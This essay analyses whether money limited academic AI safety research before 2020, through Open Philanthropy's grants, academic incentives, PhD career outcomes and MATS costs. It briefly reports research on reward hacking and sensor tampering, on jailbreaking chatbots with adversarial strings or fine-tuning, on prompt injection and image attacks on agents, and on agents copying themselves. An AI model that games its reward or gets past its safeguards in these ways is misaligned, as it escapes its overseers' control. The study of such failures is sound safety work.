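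## Was money what limited the academic route before 2020?

Money limited individual professors but not the field's main funder, Open Philanthropy. Between 2015 and 2020, it committed about $130 million to work on the risks of AI, and only about a sixth of that went to technical research at universities. Open Philanthropy was short of staff time, willing professors and well-defined research problems. A larger budget could have eased those shortages only slowly.

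### Signs that money was short

FLI's 2015 competition funded about 7% of what applicants requested, and CHAI's launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year when Stuart Russell thought he could eventually use $7 million. Both comparisons exaggerate the shortage, because many of FLI's applicants were weak and the $7 million was for a mature center. But the grant was also less than Russell thought he could spend in his first year.

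Professors interested in safety had few other donors to approach. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that Elon Musk was putting his time and considerable funding into OpenAI, and that he knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Some government agencies were interested but seemed heavily constrained. A year later, Dewey said he had not seen many new funders arrive, though the growing attention to AI could easily have brought them in.

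Donors gave more to AI in general than to AI safety. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* cites a Chronicle of Philanthropy count of about $583 million in AI-related donations between 2015 and 2019, including some grants to universities. Open Philanthropy granted about $18 million for technical safety research at universities over the same years, 3% as much.

### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

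The yearly totals below are sums of individual grants, which is how Open Philanthropy's database lists them. Open Philanthropy's review of FLI's competition gives the 2015 amount, and Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship classes covers most of the fellowship money. Many of the grants outside universities come from general knowledge of the database, so the totals are approximate and may miss small grants.

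| Year | All AI grants | Technical work at universities | Share | Largest grants elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | 100% | None |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $5.6 million | 85% | MIRI, $500,000 |
| 2017 | $41 million | $5.2 million | 13% | OpenAI, $30 million; MIRI, $3.75 million |
| 2018 | $4.2 million | $2.5 million | 60% | Ought, $525,000 |
| 2019 | $63 million | $3.6 million | 6% | Georgetown's policy center, $55 million; MIRI, $2.7 million |
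| 2020 | $15 million | $2.8 million | 19% | MIRI, $7.7 million; Ought, $1.6 million |
| Total | $131 million | $21 million | 16% | |

The university column includes grants to professors, the Open Phil AI Fellowship and the two 2018 scholarships, which Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships* describes as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety. It counts all of the 2015 grant to FLI, although FLI passed some of that money to policy projects and nonprofits. It leaves out the doctoral positions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which were open to several subjects, and the money BERI received to support CHAI. Including the BERI money would raise the 2019 share from 6% to 7%. The totals also exclude large general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which paid for much other than AI work.

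Each grant is counted in the year it was awarded, even if the recipient spent it over three to five years, so the yearly totals fluctuate. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after inflation, but the trend was too irregular to be statistically significant. It also found that the database's downloadable file labeled only three grants as AI grants, so a count based on that file would be far too low.

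Two grants make up almost two-thirds of the $131 million. The $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was more than all the technical university grants of the six years combined. Dewey described it as an active partnership in which the two organisations would pool their talents and resources. The other $55 million went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies policy. Without these two grants, the share for technical work at universities would be about 45%. Open Philanthropy was therefore fairly committed to technical work at universities in its ordinary grantmaking, but its two largest grants went to other kinds of work.

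Open Philanthropy could have afforded to spend more on university safety research. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported well over $100 million in grants for 2017, plus about $90 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mainly evaluates global health charities. Doubling the $5.2 million that went to university safety research that year would have increased the first figure by about 5% at most.

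### The shortage of grantmakers

Karnofsky said in 2016 that he was putting more into AI than into any other cause that year, but mainly in senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate quickly, and was unsure they would find any very large opportunities that year. He would normally have preferred a cause with more grant opportunities.

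The grants to professors took a lot of time. Dewey said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy's interests were somewhat unusual and hard to explain, so its staff needed to get to know the professors and students before settling on a project. In some cases, as with Percy Liang, Open Philanthropy made a small planning grant first.

A funder needed people who were qualified to judge research. Karnofsky wanted people with strong technical expertise for this, and wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined FLI's competition if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners. Leading researchers could advise, but they were extremely busy. Open Philanthropy made hiring a particularly high priority for 2018, two years after it had given AI the same priority.

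By a rough estimate, a second program officer at Open Philanthropy might have added about 14 safety researchers to the field by the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy made three large grants to professors in 2017, and a second officer who matched that pace from 2017 to 2020 would have made 12 more. The five grants it made between 2017 and 2019 averaged $1.5 million and supported about four students each, so 12 similar grants would have cost $18 million and supported 48 students. The estimate applies CHAI's rates, with 60% of the students working on safety in the narrow sense and half of those additional. It also assumes that all the students would still have been active at the end of 2022 and that Open Philanthropy could have found 12 more suitable professors, which is doubtful given how few were willing to make safety their main subject.

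The staff shortage also resulted partly from how Open Philanthropy chose to work. It could have spent far less time on each project by funding another open competition like FLI's, with larger grants and outside reviewers. A yearly competition would have brought in professors whom Dewey had never met. Open Philanthropy worried that professors would relabel their existing research, which was a good reason to be selective, but it could have renewed only the grants that led to new work.

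### Why academics had little reason to switch

The weak incentives Karnofsky had noticed in academic machine learning affected what researchers could publish, whether they could get a job, and what their colleagues thought of them.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and Dewey pointed out that these matter more than journals in the field. Conference reviewers usually want to see a new method beat older ones on a shared test, such as recognising objects in a standard set of images. In 2015 no such test existed for whether a system would resist being switched off. A paper on the subject was also likely to reach reviewers who had never thought about it, and they could reject it without finding a mistake.

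Hiring committees reinforced the problem. They judge candidates on their conference papers, letters from senior researchers, and ability to attract students and grants. A candidate in AI safety had fewer places to publish, few senior people who could write with authority about the work, and hardly any funders to name. Dylan Hadfield-Menell didn't give his successful job talk at MIT until about 2020.

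The effect of reputation is harder to measure. Karnofsky worried that alarming press coverage could lead to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation would then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. A student might reasonably have feared being associated with the subject as the press portrayed it. But indifference was probably a bigger obstacle than hostility. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and Dewey found in 2017 that talking to AI researchers and finding common ground had been easier than Open Philanthropy had expected.

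The lack of well-defined problems made all of this worse. A professor who was persuaded that advanced AI could be dangerous still needed a specific problem for a new student to work on. Karnofsky wrote that it would be difficult to build a community of researchers without concrete technical challenges. In May 2016 he tried to describe one, in which a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. The system might appear safe in testing because it only becomes capable of tampering later.

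The next month, his advisers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with three colleagues, and Karnofsky added a link to it. Their paper uses the example of a cleaning robot to introduce five problems:

- **Side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
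- **Scalable oversight:** It has to learn what its owner would approve of, although the owner has time to check only a little of its work.
- **Safe exploration:** It tries out new ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** It learned to clean offices and now has to recognise that a factory floor is different.

A student can build a small simulated world for any of these problems, measure how often existing methods fail, and try to do better. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences know how to judge this kind of result. The problems also overlapped with subjects that professors already worked on, such as robustness, which made it easier to switch to safety research but also to relabel old work. Companies supplied some of the tools that university researchers needed. Researchers at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple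 test worlds, in 2017, and OpenAI followed with *Safety Gym* in 2019.

### What money could have changed, and how fast

The times below are estimates based on conference schedules and academic careers.

| Obstacle | What a funder could pay for | Likely time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Few well-defined problems | Researchers' time to write agendas and build shared tests | One to two years |
| Few places to present work | Workshops at the main conferences | Less than a year |
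| Doubts about the subject's reputation | Long grants to respected professors | Several years, with no guarantee |
| Reluctant hiring committees | Research money that a candidate can bring to a new post | One hiring cycle for an offer; about six more years for tenure |

Money works fastest on the first two. The Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop took place in 2016, within a year of most of FLI's grants starting. Open Philanthropy also experimented with a workshop for grantees and potential grantees. Dewey was pleased with how quickly the academics took to the alignment problem, often through ideas close to their earlier research. But workshop papers add little to a job application, so students also need the main conferences to accept their work.

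A funder could perhaps have gained a year by paying for a paper like *Concrete Problems* in early 2015, but very few people understood both the long-term worries and the current methods, as writing it required. A good agenda also has to persuade people who did not help write it. *Concrete Problems* was written by respected researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and was probably more persuasive than a paper commissioned by a foundation would have been.

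Hiring new professors was too slow a way to train more researchers by 2022. A more generous funder could have helped persuade a department to hire a safety researcher in 2018 by guaranteeing several years of student funding, but the new professor's first students would still have been working on their doctorates in 2022.

### Did the funders move too slowly?

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called that rate "too slow" and wrote that the organisation should have expanded its support earlier and was now trying to catch up. He did not say how much earlier, so this was not specifically a judgement about the years before 2020, and in the same report he called the organisation's first investments in building the field "very prescient".

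Berger gave two main reasons for the delay. One was the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people. As late as 2024, Open Philanthropy had searched outside the organization for an experienced technical safety researcher to lead the program but didn't find one. The other was disappointment with the returns on its earlier technical safety spending. Berger didn't name the disappointing grants, but the university grants of 2016 to 2020 were a large part of that spending. If he had those grants in mind, slow results from universities may have made Open Philanthropy more cautious just as better AI models were making safety research easier to test. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had adjusted too slowly to that change.

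In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that a lack of both talent and strategic clarity had at first held Open Philanthropy back. He did not mention a lack of money. His account fits what Karnofsky wrote in 2016, so it is unlikely to be an excuse invented afterwards, but both accounts come from the funder. The closest thing to a grantee's view is Russell's original estimate that CHAI could use several times what it received.

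Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 (slightly less than the figure Berger had given the year before) to $157 million in 2025. It had published a detailed list of the research it wanted and changed how it approved those grants so that staff could move faster. It made more than 200 grants, averaging under $800,000. This shows that a funder can spend quickly through an open call when many researchers are ready to apply. It is weaker evidence about 2016, when the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers.

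Berger's example of a good early bet was the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to a summer program run by students connected with Stanford's existential risk group. The program later became MATS, and its first class under that name had five fellows. Coefficient Giving says MATS now runs classes of around 100 several times a year, and repeats MATS's own report that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS's staff in December 2025. Even if the 80% figure is too high, the program suggests that the best early opportunities were sometimes too small and informal to look like a way to spend a large budget.

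Money still hasn't ended the shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient Giving staff, extended the application deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied. Recruiters have a reason to stress the need, but Berger's letter explains that hiring is difficult because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies, and think they would do about as much good there.

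### The defense of caution

The main defense of the slow pace is that haste could have damaged the subject's standing among academics, as Karnofsky feared in 2016. The histories of cryonics and nanotechnology give this worry some support. A large donor moving quickly might also have attracted professors who cared only about the money.

Open Philanthropy's staff found the technical quality of MIRI's research hard to evaluate, and this affected how much they gave it. Their first grant, in 2016, was $500,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), they felt that a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement than they intended. They were particularly wary because they had made few grants in the field. In October 2017 they gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

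That was a reasonable way to treat an outsider whose work many academics doubted. The argument is less convincing for professors such as Russell, Liang and Yoshua Bengio, who were already highly regarded and whose support made the subject more respectable. More money for their students would have carried little risk of embarrassment, if the professors had time to supervise them. Bengio and his Montreal colleagues received as much as they thought they could use productively, so caution wasn't the constraint in Montreal. Russell's center is the clearest case in which Open Philanthropy could have offered more in 2016 without endangering the field's reputation.

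## Would more university-trained researchers have done useful safety work?

A larger cohort would have been worth paying for only if its members had gone on to do useful safety research. They might not have, because the field moved to large language models soon after these students began, universities reward other kinds of research, and some graduates would have helped to build more powerful AI.

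### The move to language models

Most safety-minded students who started between 2016 and 2020 worked on robots that infer what a person wants, agents in simple games, or image classifiers that can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, safety research centred on large language models, which learn to predict text. A sceptic could therefore reasonably argue that a bigger program in 2016 would have trained people in the wrong subject.

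However, some of the old research led directly to the new systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. A separate model, called a reward model, learned to predict their answers by scoring each clip. If clip A scored 2 and clip B scored 1, the reward model put the chance that a person would prefer A at 1/(1 + e^−(2 − 1)), or 73%. The robot then practised until its movements earned high scores.

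OpenAI later used much the same steps, with written answers in place of clips, to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Khanh Nguyen, a postdoc listed by CHAI, had already worked on training text generators from human ratings. In 2023, Stefano Ermon, who had received two FLI grants, and his Stanford colleagues published Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler method that needs no separate reward model. Many developers adopted it.

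The table compares the doctoral research of five people from the early programs with an example of what each published later. The later examples come from general knowledge of their papers.

| Researcher | Doctoral research | Later research on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Proving that small changes to an image can't fool a classifier | Altered images that hijack AI agents as they use websites (2024) |
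| Adam Gleave | Comparing reward functions, and exploiting game-playing agents | Removing GPT-4's safeguards by training it further (2023) |
| Sam Toyer | Whether agents that imitate a demonstration can cope with new conditions | Messages that trick a model into ignoring its instructions (2023) |
| Rohin Shah | Inferring preferences from how people have arranged the world | Weaker models judging debates between stronger ones (2024) |
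| Lawrence Chan | Learning preferences from people who behave irrationally | Whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves (2023) |

Raghunathan and Gleave continued to study how an attacker could make a system fail, but they turned to different systems. Gleave's team found that as few as 15 harmful examples could remove GPT-4's main safeguards. Toyer's group built an online game in which players attacked each other's defences, and collected more than 100,000 attacks. Shah and Chan moved further from their doctoral topics.

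These five show that the change was possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it was, because all of them stayed in safety or a neighbouring subject. Erdem Bıyık still studies how robots learn from human feedback, and Thanard Kurutach went from robot planning to Cruise, a self-driving car company. Both probably had the skills to work on language models but had good reasons to stay where they were.

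Some of the theory has been slower to come into use. Companies do not generally train chatbots as players in an assistance game. It was 2025 before CHAI students published a method that could handle a fairly complicated one, which involved building houses in the video game Minecraft.

Universities also lacked the computing power to train the largest models, so their students had to wait for companies to offer access or release smaller models openly. For people who wanted to stay in safety, the change of subject probably made some papers obsolete and required some months of learning, but most of their training remained useful.

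### What universities reward

Some alignment researchers think universities are the wrong place to work on the central problem of how to keep control of AI that is more capable than its makers. They argue that no academic field has formed around this problem, so professors and the reviewers for journals and conferences cannot judge progress on it. A student who needs publications will therefore choose an easier question that reviewers recognise.

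One critic applied this argument to the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship, which requires a supervisor to support the student's safety research and asks for a technical description of the project. The critic objected that professors have an incentive to overstate their interest when a funder is paying, and that nobody can describe an idea they haven't had. The critic guessed that, of about a dozen professors they knew something about on the institute's list, perhaps one or two would happily support a student who wanted to explore, and invited corrections.

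Defenders of doctorates reply that a PhD guarantees at least some mentoring. Supervisors want their students to publish well and find good jobs, partly because their own reputations depend on it. Students also learn to explain their work to people who don't already agree with them. If talented young people were instead given a stipend for a few years and left alone, many would probably get stuck without a mentor or any way to tell whether an idea is working.

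Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, criticizes ordinary AI research more broadly for rewarding novelty, quick publication and better average performance. A system that works 99.9% of the time would be excellent in most of AI, but safety researchers have to worry about the other 0.1% because those failures might be catastrophic.

Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. He classified the papers alone, and with such a small sample the true share of papers citing independent checks could be as high as 28%. The sample covers alignment research in general, so it does not show that universities are worse than companies. Academics are well placed to check companies' claims, although a student gets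 little credit for repeating someone else's experiment.

Pressure to publish can also bias which problems students choose. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that attacks on AI systems are often publishable because they reveal a weakness, while companies may keep their defences private. A student who needs a conference paper therefore has a reason to attack a model rather than protect one. Three of the five later projects in the table above are attacks.

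The conferences now accept many more safety papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 at the conferences it covers, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The growth came too late to help most students who began in 2016. The critics' complaint may also still hold, because a paper can count as safety research without addressing the control of very capable AI.

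*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading American universities with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It counted papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| Measure | Six universities | Five companies |
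|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses, such as medicine and persuasion | 6% | 4% |

The six universities produced about 430 safety and reliability papers and the companies about 240. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Citations are an imperfect guide to usefulness, since researchers are bound to cite papers about widely used products. The counts also include papers on bias and reliability, so many of them are about AI safety only in the broad sense.

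Strauss and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint to the alignment researchers', so a funder can't satisfy both. They think companies pay too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to how people use AI now, and that worries about existential risk spread into universities through centers such as CHAI. For catastrophic risk, the more worrying result is that companies have the most influence on alignment and testing, the two subjects closest to the narrow sense of AI safety.

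Universities have still contributed methods that companies needed. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and their collaborators adapted techniques for fooling image classifiers and used them to find strings of odd characters that made several companies' chatbots answer harmful requests. The same year, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT helped write a long critique of training on human feedback that separated problems better engineering might solve from those that need a different approach.

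Academics can publish such criticism without an AI company's permission. This freedom has become more valuable as companies have grown more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

The subject also became more respectable when Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal group had received safety funding in 2017, began to warn publicly about catastrophic risks and chaired the International AI Safety Report. A hundred more PhD students could not have done this in his place. They would have contributed mainly methods and criticism, and the best evidence for both kinds of contribution is a handful of good papers.

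### Would more PhDs have sped up AI?

A funder who trains excellent machine-learning researchers cannot stop them from taking jobs making AI more powerful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows where new AI PhDs went, based on a survey of departments in the United States and Canada.

| Year | New AI PhDs | To industry | To academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
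| 2016 | 201 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The totals include a few people who went into government but exclude those who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. Counting those excluded lowers the 2024 industry share to about 63%. From 2016 to 2022, the years relevant to this question, 1,220 of 1,728 graduates (71%) went to industry.

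Industry includes many firms that do not build advanced AI, as well as safety jobs such as those of Ethan Perez at Anthropic, Shah at Google DeepMind and Toyer at OpenAI. The share who made AI more powerful is therefore far below 71%.

Several people from the early programs worked on more powerful AI, including the Open Phil fellows Aidan Gomez at Cohere and Noam Brown at OpenAI. At CHAI, Michael Dennis studied how to generate training environments automatically. He then joined Google DeepMind and helped develop Genie, a model that generates playable worlds.

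The safety money probably had little to do with the most important of these careers, because Gomez and Brown would almost certainly have succeeded in AI without it. Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years before he became a fellow. Brown helped build a program that beat professional poker players the year before his award.

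Safety research that also makes AI more useful is harder to judge. Training on human feedback made language models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them pleasant enough to use that companies could sell them. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described a strategy of building AI that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the rest of AI. This strategy requires making AI better at research, and some researchers reject it because they think any AI strong enough to help would already be dangerous.

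The danger also depends on how the funder spends the money. Most fellowship winners would have done a PhD anyway, so fellowships add few machine-learning researchers. New professorships could add more. In the central estimate for ten endowed chairs, 30 of the 100 students were additional safety researchers, and 40 worked on something other than safety. If all 100 places had gone to people who would otherwise have left AI, the program would have added more AI researchers outside safety than additional safety researchers.

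That is an extreme case, because most good applicants would have found a place elsewhere. Even in that case, the ten chairs would have admitted only 20 students a year, about 6% of the number of AI PhDs in the 2022 survey. The effect on the speed of AI progress would probably have been small, but a funder should still subtract it from the benefit, which was also small.

### Shorter training programs

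MATS gives people a few months of research under a working safety researcher. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes a 12-week program with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of participants continue for another six to 12 months. The autumn program lasts 10 weeks and pays $5,000 a month, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

When raising money for summer 2025, Kidd put the cost at $35,000 per participant. This appears to leave out the extension, and it excludes whatever employers pay for the mentors' time.

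The best figures on what participants do afterwards come from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), a survey of alumni from the first four programs. Of the 72 people who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research. But only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, the share among all alumni was about 36%.

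Some MATS alumni have also gone into ordinary AI development. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni described their work as AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Later results look good, but the same warning applies. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of participants in one extension were working full-time on safety within five months. MATS also surveyed alumni in 2025, but cautions that engaged and successful people were more likely to answer. The share of respondents at safety organisations is 50% to 80% or more in the summary but 83% to 100% in the accompanying table, so neither range is reliable enough to use here.

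Company residencies fall between MATS and a PhD in length. Google Brain started a one-year paid residency in 2016, and OpenAI later ran a six-month one, but both taught general AI research. In late 2024, Anthropic announced a six-month safety fellowship with a stipend of $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for research costs. That comes to roughly $115,000 per person over the six months.

| Route | Length | Direct cost per person | Share working on safety |
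|---|---|---|---|
| PhD at CHAI | 5.8 years, at the US median | About $363,000 | About 60% of students at the end of 2022 |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | About $35,000 | 36% to 78% of early alumni |
| Anthropic's first fellowship | Six months | About $115,000 | No comparable figure |

Per person working on safety, MATS cost between $45,000 and $97,000, compared with about $605,000 for a PhD at CHAI. The comparison favors MATS because its figure leaves out participants' earlier training, which someone else paid for. Among the alumni surveyed in 2024, 40% had a master's degree and 20% a PhD. Many participants were also already committed to safety work. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of participants chose independent alignment research when asked what they might have done without the program, though they could give more than one answer.

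A similar program could have started much earlier. Suppose six of the dozen or so safety researchers at the main employers in late 2016 had each taken three trainees twice a year from 2017 to 2022. They would have trained 216 people for about $7.6 million. At the MATS rates, 78 to 168 of those trainees would have stayed in safety. If half of those who stayed would not have done so without the program, it would have added 39 to 84 researchers.

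The lower figure is more believable. The survey dates from 2024, when many more organisations were hiring, whereas trainees in 2017 would have entered a field of fewer than 100 people with very few jobs. The six mentors would also have had less time for their own research. Still, the estimate compares well with funding ten chairs, which would have added about 30 researchers for around $27 million by the end of 2022.

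### Researchers or mentors?

MATS depends on experienced researchers as mentors, but they don't all need doctorates. Its mentors have included Perez, Owain Evans and Alex Turner, who have PhDs, and Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger, who don't. No count of mentors' degrees appears to be public, so it is unclear how much smaller the program would have been without university-trained researchers.

Perez is one university-trained researcher who did useful safety work. At Anthropic, he helped supervise MATS participants on a 2024 study in which two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debates, compared with 60% without them. The project continued an idea from his PhD and trained several new researchers.

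Mentoring probably adds more researchers to the field than it occupies. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors, or about three participants per mentor. A mentor who took three people twice a year for three years would train 18, at a cost of $630,000. Even at the low rate of 36%, six or seven would stay in safety. Some of them would have found another mentor or entered the field anyway, but if only two or three would not have, the mentor would still have added more than one researcher.

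Few of the extra PhD students in 2022 could have led research immediately. A fourth-year PhD student can help a beginner with experiments but may not yet be able to choose a good problem for them. A comment on Sam Holton's page on the EA Forum argues that the number of researchers the field can absorb depends largely on how many people can lead research. The extra students would have begun to ease the shortage of research leaders in about 2023 to 2025, after the 2022 deadline.

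By 2026 the shortage of mentors had probably eased. That summer MATS had about 100 mentors for around 120 participants, whom it chose from roughly 2,200 applicants. Money was also a limit before then, since Kidd was asking donors to pay for more places in the 2025 program.

A larger cohort would therefore have contributed more by training people after 2022 than by writing papers before then, provided that enough of its members stayed in safety and wanted to teach. Universities needed some of these teachers. In the MATS extension that followed the winter 2023–24 program, 22% of participants were pursuing a PhD and needed professors who could supervise safety research.
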